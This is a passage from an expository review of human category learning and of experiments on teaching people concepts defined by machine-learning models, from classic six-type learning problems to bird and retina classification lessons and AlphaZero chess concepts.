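The original study had only six subjects. Nosofsky and colleagues repeated it with 120 undergraduates. Each worked on two of the problems, so 40 people attempted each type. Learning ended after four consecutive rounds of eight trials without an error, or after 400 trials. The order of difficulty was the same as in the original study, and the differences among Types III, IV and V were not significant. Within these three types, people made the most errors on objects that broke the main rule.

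Learning Type VI is close to memorising eight separate answers, yet 36 of the 40 students who attempted it reached the criterion. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that someone has found a rule. A researcher can't check by showing new objects either, because the eight objects are the whole set, as Kurtz (2005) points out in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*. These experiments measure how quickly people learn a category, which is only indirect evidence of what they have understood.

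### The length of the shortest rule

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category is harder to learn the longer its shortest logical formula is. In the formulas here, S, B and L stand for square, black and large, and S′, B′ and L′ stand for triangle, white and small. Letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". A formula's length is the number of letters in it, counting repetitions.

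A list of the four objects in group A always has 12 letters. For Type I, the list shrinks to one:

SBL + SBL′ + SB′L + SB′L′ = SB + SB′ = S

Size drops out first, because both sizes of every square are in the group, and then colour drops out for the same reason. In Type II, only size drops out:

SBL + SBL′ + S′B′L + S′B′L′ = SB + S′B′

This formula has four letters, and no formula for Type II can have fewer. If shape appeared only once in the formula, changing a square to a triangle could move objects into the group or out of it, but never both. In Type II the change moves black objects out and white objects in, so shape must appear at least twice, and by the same argument so must colour.

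Type VI hardly shrinks at all. Its shortest formula, S(BL + B′L′) + S′(BL′ + B′L), still has ten letters.

Feldman gives the formula lengths as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty exactly. However, his methods don't guarantee the shortest formula, and two of his formulas are longer than necessary. Type III can be written with four letters, as SL + BL′, and Type IV with five, as S(B + L) + BL. The table compares both sets of lengths with the average number of errors per person in the 1994 experiment, which is the published error rate multiplied by 400 trials.

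| Type | Average errors | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| III | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| IV | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| V | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| VI | 57 | 10 | 10 |

The true lengths still separate the easiest and hardest types from the rest. But they predict that Types II and III should be equally hard, and the students made nearly twice as many errors on Type III.

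The lengths also depend on the available connectives. If "exactly one of these two is true" counted as a single connective, Type II would need only two letters and Type VI only three. Type VI's formula would then be shorter than Type V's formula using "and", "or" and "not", although Type VI is much harder to learn. The theory works only if people build their rules from "and", "or" and "not".

The six types are too few to test such a theory, so Feldman tested 41, including some with four properties. His 215 subjects saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. All the examples and non-examples of an invented species were on the screen together for 10 to 20 seconds, and then people classified each amoeba from memory. They did worse as the formulas grew longer, and better when there were fewer examples than non-examples.

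Formula length and the choice of group together accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Within individual families of types, length alone accounted for 37% to 98% of the variation. However, two of the six families contained only three types, so a close fit in those families is weak evidence.

Group size may explain the older finding that people learn "black and large" more easily than "black or large". Both formulas have two letters, but only one of the four combinations of colour and size satisfies "and", while three satisfy "or". Feldman suggests that people find "and" easier because its examples form the smaller group.

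Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, considered the result important but asked how far it extends beyond categories made of yes-or-no properties. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested a wide range of two-dimensional categories, some regular and some highly irregular. They found that complexity, measured as the length of a category's shortest description, predicted people's performance well.

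### Learning from remembered examples

People may also learn these categories without forming any rule. ALCOVE, a model that Kruschke published in 1992, stores every training example and classifies a new object by its similarity to the stored ones. It also learns how much attention to give each property, and the more attention a property gets, the more a difference in it reduces similarity.

A simplified version shows how attention could make Type II easier than Type IV. Suppose all three properties get equal attention, and each difference between two objects divides their similarity by 4. In Type II, the large black square has a similarity of 1 to itself, 1/4 to the small black square, 1/16 to the large white triangle and 1/64 to the small white triangle. Its total similarity to its own group is 1.33. To the other group it is

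1/4 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.625

If the probability of a correct answer is the group's share of the total, that probability is 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.625), or 68%, for all eight objects. In Type IV the average is 75%, so Type IV should be easier.

Now suppose the learner notices that size is irrelevant in Type II and divides its attention between shape and colour. Each gets 1.5 times as much attention as before, so a difference in shape or colour divides similarity by 8 (4 to the power of 1.5), and a difference in size has no effect. The probability of a correct answer in Type II rises to 80%. The same shift would lower the average in Type IV to 69%, because size matters there as much as the other two properties. The shift in attention therefore makes Type II easier than Type IV, reversing their earlier order, although the learner never states a rule.

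Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four models to their learning curves, and ALCOVE fitted best overall. Nosofsky and Johansen add that models of this kind account for several other results that seem to show people using rules.

Kurtz tested whether attention also affects how similar objects look to people after learning. Students who had learned a Type II problem did not rate pairs that matched on one relevant property as more similar than pairs that matched on the irrelevant one. Rated similarity correlated at 0.45 and 0.40 with matches on the two relevant properties, at 0.42 with matches on the irrelevant property, and at 0.62 with matches on both relevant properties together. Kurtz concludes that the students had recoded the objects into something like "black square or white triangle", rather than merely weighting the properties differently.

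### Rules held with uncertainty

The account by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) keeps logical rules but makes them probabilistic. The learner considers many rules at once and judges each by

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The first factor favours short rules, and the second favours rules that fit the examples, while allowing for a few exceptions.

In Type V, the rule "squares" gets six of the eight objects right, and the full rule, which has six letters, gets all eight. Suppose each letter divides a rule's relative probability by 5, and each mistake divides it by 20. After one round of eight objects, the relative probability of "squares" is 1/5 × 1/20², or 1/2,000, and that of the full rule is 1/5⁶, or 1/15,625, so the learner should prefer "squares" by about eight to one. After a second round, "squares" has made four mistakes, and she should prefer the full rule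 by about fifty to one. She would therefore learn the main rule quickly but keep making mistakes on the exceptions for a while, as the students in the 1994 experiment did.

This pattern doesn't favour rules over remembered examples, because ALCOVE predicts it too. Hahn and Chater (1998) doubt that experiments can decide between the two approaches, since each includes so many different models that it can fit a wide range of data. They suggest testing particular models instead. The choice between approaches may matter less for predicting how hard a machine's concept will be to learn, because neither can predict anything without a list of the properties people notice.

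### When Type II loses its advantage

Researchers have often taken people's success with Type II as evidence that they use rules. *Pigeon category learning* (2019), a study of pigeons on the six problems, calls this success the accepted hallmark of rule use in these tasks. But the advantage of Type II over Type IV depends on how researchers set up the experiment.

Squares and triangles in black and white are easy to describe. Kurtz instead used patterned squares that differed in texture, border colour and whether they had a diagonal line, and gave 109 students up to 72 trials. During learning, accuracy was 71% for Type II and 72% for Type IV, and on the test afterwards it was 82% for both. More students mastered Type II (44%) than Type IV (26%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

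In two earlier experiments that Kurtz describes, people learned Type IV more easily than Type II, the reverse of the usual order. In one, by Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), the objects differed in properties that people can't easily attend to separately. The attention account predicts this reversal, because learners who can't ignore the irrelevant property have to rely on overall similarity, which makes Type IV easier. In the other, by Love (2002), people rated how pleasant the objects were and learned the groups only incidentally, and Type II was as hard as Type VI.

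*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis, 2013) repeated the six problems online with 38 people per type. Types II to V had similar learning curves, and many people never mastered them. Raising the payment from $0.75 to as much as $4.50 made no significant difference. Some people had thought that the rule changed between blocks, so the researchers added questions to check that people understood the instructions, and went back to simple geometric shapes. The results were then closer to the laboratory results, but Types II and IV still had similar learning curves. By the end, 73% of people had mastered Type II and 56% had mastered Type IV.

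Crump and colleagues also cite a 2013 series of experiments by Kurtz and others, who attribute the Type II advantage to instructions that emphasise verbal rules. If so, the classic order partly reflects what people think the task is, because whether they look for a rule or for resemblance among the objects depends on which they expect to find.

Which property is irrelevant also matters. According to *REFRESH*, a paper on how people weigh perceptual dimensions, one series of experiments found the advantage only when size was irrelevant, and another found it only when shape was. Further experiments found that people learned Type II better when the two values of the irrelevant property were closer together. The logical formula has the same length in all these cases, so its length cannot predict the differences.

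### Boundaries that are hard to put into words

Many categories depend on properties that vary continuously. For example, discs filled with stripes can differ in the width and tilt of the stripes, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In a rule-based category, the boundary can be put into words, such as "wide stripes" for widths above 50. In an information-integration category, the boundary combines both dimensions, for example by requiring that width and tilt add up to more than 100, and people have no everyday expression for the sum of a width and an angle.

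Researchers can turn one task into the other by plotting the discs on a graph of width against tilt and rotating all the points by 45 degrees. The distances between the points stay the same, so a learner who relies only on overall similarity should find both tasks equally hard. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) report that people do far better on the rule-based task, while pigeons and rats perform identically on both.

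One explanation is that people have two learning systems, one that tests rules they can state and another that gradually learns associations without such rules. COVIS, one such theory, links the first system to language. Rosedahl and colleagues cite evidence that people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, do worse on a rule-based card-sorting test but not on tasks that require judging similarity across many features. But macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, do better on rule-based tasks, so language can't be the whole explanation.

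Other evidence comes from the order of training. In two experiments, *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration, but Not Rule-Based Category Learning* compared people who began with easy examples, began with difficult ones or saw examples in random order. Starting with difficult examples helped people learn information-integration categories but not rule-based ones. Easy examples may encourage people to adopt a simple rule that they later have to give up. We would also expect this result if people have two learning systems, but a single system that can try different strategies might produce it too.

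To settle the question, researchers need to know which strategy each person used, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal it. If the discs are spread evenly over all widths and tilts, someone who looks only at width will still be right 75% of the time in the information-integration task. Researchers therefore fit models of different strategies to each person's answers and see which fits best. Donkin, Newell and colleagues compared 27 such models in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks* and found that the strategy they attributed to people depended markedly on which models they included, what data they collected and how they chose between models. Conclusions about separate systems in the brain often rely on these attributions, so those conclusions are uncertain too.

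The difference in performance matters for machine concepts whether people have one system or two. In the two-neuron layer described at the beginning, the broken-promise feature was the direction (0.7, 0.7), halfway between the neurons for recipes and tennis. For a network, a diagonal direction is no more complicated than any other. But if a feature runs diagonally across two dimensions that people perceive separately, such as width and tilt, it forms an information-integration category, which people will probably learn slowly and struggle to describe.

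### How many variables people can combine

In Type VI, you can't use an object's colour to categorise it without knowing both its shape and its size. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005), people interpreted graphs of interactions between different numbers of variables. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. The paper concludes that four interacting variables are about the most people can process at once.

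The limit applies to variables that people must consider together, and a concept may involve many variables that don't interact. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' explanation of "bedroom", each of the 37 objects adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever else is in the picture, so a person could add them up one at a time, though doing so is tedious.

A second experiment by Kurtz suggests that people can learn from many such variables quite easily. The patterned squares now differed in five properties. In one version of the task, every member of a group had at least four of the five features typical of that group. People learned this category more easily than a Type II category, which depended on only two properties, so difficulty doesn't always increase with the number of relevant properties.

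Categories defined by relations, such as "the larger shape is above the smaller one", may not benefit from resemblance in the same way. Jung and Hummel's *Making Probabilistic Relational Categories Learnable* starts from theories in which people learn a relational category by finding the relations that all its examples share. Under these theories, a category should be extremely hard to learn if each relation holds in most examples but none holds in all. People learned such categories much more easily when the researchers asked them to choose the "winning" object in each picture instead of naming the category. As with Type II, the difficulty of a category can depend on the question people are asked.

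### Which properties to count

To calculate the difficulty of a machine's concept, a researcher first has to decide in which properties to write it. Any logical measure of difficulty depends on this choice. Suppose a network has a feature X that is active on black squares and white triangles and on nothing else. If formulas can use X in place of S, Type II has the formula X, with a single letter. "Square", which was the formula for Type I, becomes

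XB + X′B′

because squares are the black objects that activate X and the white objects that don't. The lengths of the two types have changed places. A learner who perceived X directly and had no sense of shape should find Type II easy and Type I hard.

The length of a formula in the network's own features is therefore a poor guide to how hard people will find the concept, because every feature has a length of one when written in terms of itself. To make a useful prediction, we would have to write the concept in properties that people already perceive or can name. For the broken-promise unit, a reader who recognises promises and notices whether someone kept them needs only two properties, "promise" and "not kept". A reader who could perceive only individual words would need a very long list ("promised", "pledged", "swore", "guaranteed") and would still miss cases that use none of those words,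 such as the brother who never rang.

People differ in which properties they can use to learn a category. A layperson can learn the protein latent that responds to the sequence HRD as a three-condition rule about letters. Zinc-binding sites may have no comparably short rule in letters, but a biochemist who can recognise them from experience already has the concept as a single property. The same latent can therefore be trivial for one person and close to a Type VI problem for another, so a difficulty score has to specify which properties it assumes a person can use.

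People who lack the property may fall back on overall resemblance or memorise the examples, as learners of the hard types did. They may also acquire the property. *Mere Exposure Alters Category Learning of Novel Objects* (2010) reports that simply seeing unfamiliar objects changes how people later learn to categorise them. Kurtz cites experiments in which people who had learned a category came to see its members as more alike. A prediction based on what a newcomer perceives may therefore overestimate how hard a concept will be after practice.

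Models based on remembered examples need only the similarity between each pair of examples, not a list of properties. A neural network can supply these similarities if its scores match people's judgements. In Zimmermann and colleagues' automated forced-choice task, DreamSim's similarity scores predicted which units people would find easy or hard, at least when the query images came from the extremes. That doesn't show that such scores can predict how quickly people learn a concept, because the subjects saw all the reference images at once and didn't have to remember anything.

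A test of learning could put the same similarities into a model such as ALCOVE to predict how many errors people will make on each of a hundred features before they master it. The laboratory results suggest that some of the features should depend on a combination of properties, as Type II does, because a single measure of overall similarity would rank these features as harder than people might find them. They also suggest that the instructions should vary, since people who expect a rule and people who expect a resemblance may find different features hard.

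## Teaching machine-defined categories to novices

In the laboratory experiments on the six problems, learners saw all eight objects repeatedly. A network's concept may apply to millions of texts or pictures, and a learner may have time for only twenty, so someone has to choose which twenty. In machine teaching, the teacher who makes this choice knows the target concept but can't convey it to the learner directly. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who wants her students to classify rocks. She knows the boundaries between the kinds of rock but can only show samples, so she looks for the most informative ones.

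### Two examples instead of seventy-one

The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every alternative the learner considers possible.

Suppose the striped discs have whole-number stripe widths from 1 to 100, and "wide" means a width above 50. The learner knows that there is a cut-off, but not where it is. The teacher shows her a disc of width 50, labelled "narrow", and a disc of width 51, labelled "wide". Only one cut-off fits both examples. A single example wouldn't be enough, because the narrow disc alone would also fit every higher cut-off, so the teaching dimension is 2.

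Random examples are much less efficient. If the learner sees 20 different discs chosen at random, the chance that they include both of the crucial ones is

(20 × 19) / (100 × 99) ≈ 3.8%

and on average about nine cut-offs will still fit what she has seen. She would need 71 random discs for an even chance of finding the exact cut-off.

A teacher helps more as the scale gets finer. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner who has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. With random examples, the learner needs on the order of 1,000. If she chooses her own questions and always asks about the middle of the remaining interval, she needs about 10. A teacher needs only two examples, placed 0.001 apart on either side of the threshold, but the threshold could still be anywhere between them. On a continuous scale, no finite set of examples rules out every other threshold, so the classic teaching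 dimension is infinite, as *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) points out.

The result also depends on how the learner chooses among the rules that still fit the examples. Some learning programs, such as support vector machines, put the boundary halfway between the nearest examples from each group. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that any two points on opposite sides of the threshold, at equal distances from it, will teach such a program the exact threshold. Discs of width 20 and 81 would therefore work as well as discs of width 50 and 51.

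### What the teacher has to guess

A person who sees discs of width 50 and 51 will probably not notice the difference. She may look for another difference, such as a slight change in tilt, and learn the wrong rule. The two examples are enough only for someone who already knows that width matters, pays attention to it, can see the difference and remembers both discs.

A teacher who is wrong about the learner can do harm even with perfect examples. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who estimates the slope of a line through the origin from a single point (x, y), but cautiously pulls the estimate towards zero:

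estimate = xy / (x² + λ)

λ measures her caution. If the true slope is 2 and λ is 0.5, she estimates 1.33 from the accurate example (1, 2). To teach her a slope of 2, the teacher has to exaggerate and show (1, 3). A learner with no caution would estimate a slope of 3 from that same example.

People's starting beliefs are harder to measure than λ. The theory treats all rules that fit the examples equally, but people don't. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to sort drawings of bugs by a rule with exceptions, and both the people and small neural networks were biased towards simple rules. *Becoming the Expert* (Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2015) points out that early theory also assumed students never forget. It cites Patil and colleagues (2014), who found that people learned simple one-dimensional categories better when the teaching method took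 their limited memory into account.

### Insects, moths and woodpeckers

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, replaced the perfect learner with a more forgiving model. Their imaginary learner follows one rule at a time and keeps it as long as it gives the right answers. After a mistake she switches to another rule at random, and the probability of choosing rule h is

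P(h) ∝ P₀(h) × Π 1 / (1 + e^(α|h(x)|))

where the product runs over the examples x that the rule gets wrong. P₀(h) is the rule's probability before the lesson, |h(x)| is how confidently it classifies the example, and α is how much mistakes count. With α = 2, a rule that is confidently wrong about an example (|h(x)| = 1) keeps only 12% of its probability, while one that is narrowly wrong (|h(x)| = 0.1) keeps 45%. Clear examples therefore do more to discredit bad rules at the start. Their program, STRICT, repeatedly picks the example that promises the largest reduction in the learner's errors, and in practice it begins with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. A rival program, SetCover, assumes that learners drop a rule at its first mistake, and begins with difficult examples.

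The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, 780 workers learned to tell apart two invented insect species that differed in the size and colour of their heads. In another, 300 learned to distinguish butterflies from moths, and in a third, 520 learned to recognise an endangered woodpecker. Some groups had no lesson, and the others saw examples chosen by STRICT, by SetCover or at random. All the workers then classified 10 or 16 new images without feedback.

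Singla and colleagues found that workers taught by STRICT did better than untaught workers in all three tasks (p < 0.001 for insects and woodpeckers, p = 0.01 for butterflies), though they plot the error rates rather than listing them. The evidence that STRICT beats random examples is weaker (p = 0.05 for insects, p = 0.07 for woodpeckers). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing any labelled examples, rather than the ones STRICT chose.

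STRICT needs a list of rules that learners might start with. For the butterflies, Singla and colleagues estimated the rules from labels given by 60 other workers, so the list included common mistakes, such as labeling certain moths as butterflies.

### Adapting to each learner

STRICT shows everyone the same sequence. Johns and colleagues instead updated their model of each student after every answer, then chose the image that should most reduce that student's future errors. They taught four sets of categories: three Chinese characters, five butterfly species, four kinds of seabed animal, and four plant genera, shown by their leaves. The lesson used only three images per category, and the test used ten new ones for each. Each combination of teaching method and category set had 25 to 35 participants.

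On average across the four sets, people taught by the adaptive method classified 73% of the test images correctly, compared with 67% for people taught with random examples (p = 0.014). The score was 64% when the program chose images by the same criterion but assumed that the student always answered correctly. The adaptation seems to matter more than the criterion, at least for these categories.

Another group repeatedly saw only the most typical image of each category. These students did well during the lesson because they came to recognise the images, but they scored just 58% on new ones.

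The adaptive method taught the leaf categories no better than random examples did. Each category was a genus whose species look different, but students tended to assume that a category has one typical appearance and often concentrated on a single species. The program measured similarity with a network trained on the correct labels, and nothing in that training would make its measurements reflect the students' assumption.

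### Showing learners where to look

A correct label doesn't tell a learner which part of the picture matters. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, therefore also showed learners heatmaps from a network trained on the same categories. After a learner answered, the display alternated between the picture and its heatmap, which might highlight the white spots on a butterfly's wing. Their program, EXPLAIN, extends STRICT by favouring typical pictures whose heatmaps have small, sharply defined highlights.

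About 40 Mechanical Turk workers per group saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 new images without heatmaps or feedback. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Categories | Chance level | Random images | Random images with heatmaps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 20% | 65% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Three conditions in retinal scans | 33% | 51% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
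| Three Chinese characters | 33% | 47% | 59% | 52% | 46% |
| The same characters, with similarity judged by people | 33% | – | – | 53% | 65% |

Comparing the two random groups isolates the effect of the heatmaps. The heatmaps added about 12 points for the retinal scans and for the characters, but only 2 for the butterflies. With 40 people giving 20 answers each, a difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 5 points, so the butterfly results could all be due to chance.

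The choice of images had a less consistent effect. EXPLAIN scored 10 points higher than random images with heatmaps on the retinal scans, but 13 points lower on the characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the network and people differed on which characters look alike. They asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance, used the groupings to build a new similarity measure, and reached 65%. But they also replaced the automatic ratings of heatmap clarity with their own, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new measure alone. Luck may also have played a part. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw the same sequence, and its fourth character was so unusual that almost everyone got it wrong. In a random group, a bad sequence affects only one learner.

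### Teaching people what a classifier will answer

The correct answer in these experiments is the true species or condition. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), it was instead the label given by an image classifier, ResNet-50, even when that label was wrong. The 631 subjects saw a picture with two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and had to say which one the classifier had chosen.

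Bayesian teaching chooses examples by simulating the learner. Let d be the picture, y the classifier's label for it and E a set of examples. The probability of showing E is

P(E | y, d) ∝ f(y | d, E)

where f is the probability that a model of the learner, having seen E, gives the label y. Yang and colleagues used a modified version of the same classifier as the model of the learner. In the full version of the task, people saw two helpful examples of each label, with heatmaps.

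People with full explanations predicted 55.0% of the classifier's labels, and people without any predicted 49.8%. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, so someone who always chose the true label would have scored 33%.

| | No explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct predictions when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

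Yang and colleagues conclude that people project their own beliefs onto the classifier, and that explanations reduce this tendency. Judging by the same figures, though, people seem mostly to have become more suspicious of the classifier. Without explanations, they chose the true label for 85% of the pictures the classifier got right and 67% of those it got wrong. With explanations, the shares fell to 79% and 56%. The gap, which reflects how well people distinguish the classifier's successes from its failures, grew by only about 5 points. If these rates held for a classifier that was right more than about 64% of the time, explanations would lower people's overall accuracy at predicting its labels.

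The experiment doesn't show that people learned anything lasting about the classifier either, because they received no feedback and the examples stayed on the screen while they answered. The program had chosen those examples to lead a learner to the classifier's label for that picture, so the examples may also have revealed the answer, a known problem in forward simulation.

*VisionLogic* (2025) comes closer to a lesson followed by a test. People study pictures with a model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output for new pictures without explanations, though they can look back at the training examples. A control group sees no explanations. Participants practise predicting an output rather than recognising a particular concept.

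### Categories that only the model has

Bird species have names and field guides, and experts can check the labels. Other categories have known labels but no visual signs that people recognise. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, while ophthalmologists do no better than chance. A teacher could mark a learner's answers against the patients' records, but would not know which visual features to point out.

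For some categories, the labels also come from the model. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used a network to propose groups of similar-looking tissue in colorectal tumours, from which researchers selected five. These groups improved predictions of whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, so they carry medical information. But a learner who sorts tissue into them correctly has shown only that she agrees with the network. The link between the groups and the cancer's spread needs separate evidence.

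Researchers should prepare lessons differently when only a model has the category being taught. Singla and colleagues removed teaching images that contradicted the simple rule they wanted to teach. For a machine-defined category, the same step could remove exactly the cases where the model's concept differs from the nearest human one. If the "feathers" unit also responds to fringed curtains, removing the curtain images would teach people a concept they already had. The researcher also has to decide how strongly the unit must activate for an image to count as a member, a decision that familiar categories such as woodpeckers don't require.

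Apart from a study that taught chess grandmasters concepts from the game system AlphaZero, few if any experiments from 2025 or 2026 have taught people a feature from inside a model and then tested whether they learned it. In most recent studies, people give a judgment straight away. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 people described synthetic images or matched them to words or photographs. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged whether a model's concepts looked interpretable. Colin and colleagues asked about a different feature on every trial, so their subjects had no chance to improve at any one. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave people two hours with a model's features but let them explore freely instead of teaching them a chosen feature.

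*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related experiment that taught a search strategy instead of a category. One task was to find a blockage in a system of water pipes using pressure measurements. Some people learned on their own, some read explanations written by a language model, and some read explanations written by experts. The paper concludes that the language model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach people the strategy. The expert group is worth copying because it shows how much a good explanation could have achieved.

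### Requirements for a teaching test

A sound test of whether people have learned a model's category has five parts. A pretest measures what they already know. A comparison group gets either no lesson or a lesson with random examples. The test after the lesson uses new items, a later test measures what people remember, and in a transfer task they use the category in a different setting.

| Study | Pretest | Comparison group | New test items | Delayed test | Transfer task |
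|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | No | Untaught and random | Yes | No | No |
| Johns and colleagues | No, only a survey of familiarity | Random | Yes | No | No |
| Mac Aodha and colleagues | No | Random | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No explanations | No separate lesson and test | No | No |

The lack of a pretest matters least when researchers randomly assign people to groups and leave one group untaught, because that group shows how well people do without the lesson. But a pretest also shows whether a category was worth teaching. Most people would recognise texts about broken promises before any lesson, so a high score afterwards would be little evidence that the teaching worked. The pretest should use its own items and give no feedback, so that people don't learn the category from it.

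Researchers need an untaught group to show that people learned something, and a group taught with randomly chosen examples to show that the choice of examples helped. Neither Johns and colleagues nor Mac Aodha and colleagues had an untaught group, so their gains over random examples don't show how much people learned in total.

All the lessons in these experiments were short, and the test followed immediately. Someone who remembers a few striking pictures for five minutes could do well on such a test and fail it a week later. Without a delayed test, nobody knows whether the better teaching methods also improved retention.

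In the transfer task, people who learned a category from letters might have to find it in complaints or recorded conversations. Some of the new items should resemble the old ones but fall outside the category. *Transferable XAI* (2026) warns that people may carry over too little from an earlier explanation to benefit from it, or so much that they misunderstand the new system.

A model's feature may itself also fail to transfer to new material. Tian and colleagues found features that missed many texts people could not distinguish from the features' own examples. If the broken-promise latent is active on letters but mostly inactive on conversations, a learner who applies the concept correctly to conversations will get a low score. Researchers should therefore check how the feature behaves on the new material before teaching it.

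## Teaching experts what a superhuman game system knows

Novices could learn to recognise moths and woodpeckers because experts had already worked out the categories. A program that plays a game better than any person may have concepts that even experts lack, and perhaps only experts know enough to learn them. Researchers have tried to teach experts such concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

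*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) first tested whether the network contains concepts that chess players already have. It used probes, simple formulas fitted to predict a concept from a network's activations. The concepts ranged from whether there was a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to how safe the king was. The probes predicted many of these concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw board position, although the predictions tended to be incomplete. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but AlphaZero may not use it to choose a move. Because researchers must define a concept before probing for it, this method can't find concepts that people lack.

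Human concepts may also be easier to find in some layers than in others. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which they describe as "alien". The drop could mean that new concepts have replaced the human ones, or just that the later layers no longer need the information.

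### Concepts from better and worse lines of play

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. A journal published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The method relies on AlphaZero's search, which rates many lines of play (sequences of moves by both sides) from the same position. Schut and colleagues compared the line that AlphaZero chose with one that it rated lower. If a concept is the reason for the better plan, its feature should be more active along the better line. Let z⁺ₜ be one layer's activations after move t of the better line, and z⁻ₜ those after move t of the worse line. The concept is a direction v, found by solving

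minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty on the total keeps most of the numbers in v at zero. A v of all zeros would satisfy these inequalities, so a working version must also require the better line to score higher by some margin.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the required margin is 1. After the first move, the better line's activations differ from the worse line's by +2 on the first neuron and −1 on the second. After the next move, the differences are +1 and +0.5. The solution is v = (1, 0), which gives margins of 2 and 1. The second neuron gets zero weight because its differences have opposite signs, while the first neuron's activation is higher along the better line both times.

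Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off at later moves, so fewer directions fit all the comparisons.

To find advanced concepts, they used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would be expected to take

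1 / (1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 61%

of the points in a match between them. Both were already strong, so whatever separated them had probably developed late in training.

### Filtering by teachability and novelty

A direction that fits one position may be useless in every other, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from it. They collected more positions, which they call prototypes, where the same v separates the better line from the worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest to choose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

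The student taught with prototypes improved much more than a control student taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it had reached a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. It also became better than the control student on random positions, so the prototypes may have taught general chess skill as well as a particular concept.

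This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the student start below 20% agreement, so the stage seems to have removed mostly concepts that earlier versions already had. People may still be unable to learn a concept that passed, because the student shared its teacher's architecture and much of its training.

The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild v as a weighted sum of k directions from one set or the other:

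novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

In an earlier comparison, AlphaZero's games also covered more independent directions in the activations than human games did. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games covered 7,857, a difference of about 5%. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but a direction isn't necessarily a useful idea about chess.

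Passing the novelty filter is also fairly weak evidence that people don't know a concept. The concepts came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so we would expect them to fit those games somewhat better than human games, and any positive difference was enough to pass. A grandmaster may also know an idea but not play it. As Schut and colleagues point out, AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people also exploit an opponent's limited time and energy. A sound plan that requires twenty precise moves may still be a bad choice for a tired player.

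### Four grandmasters

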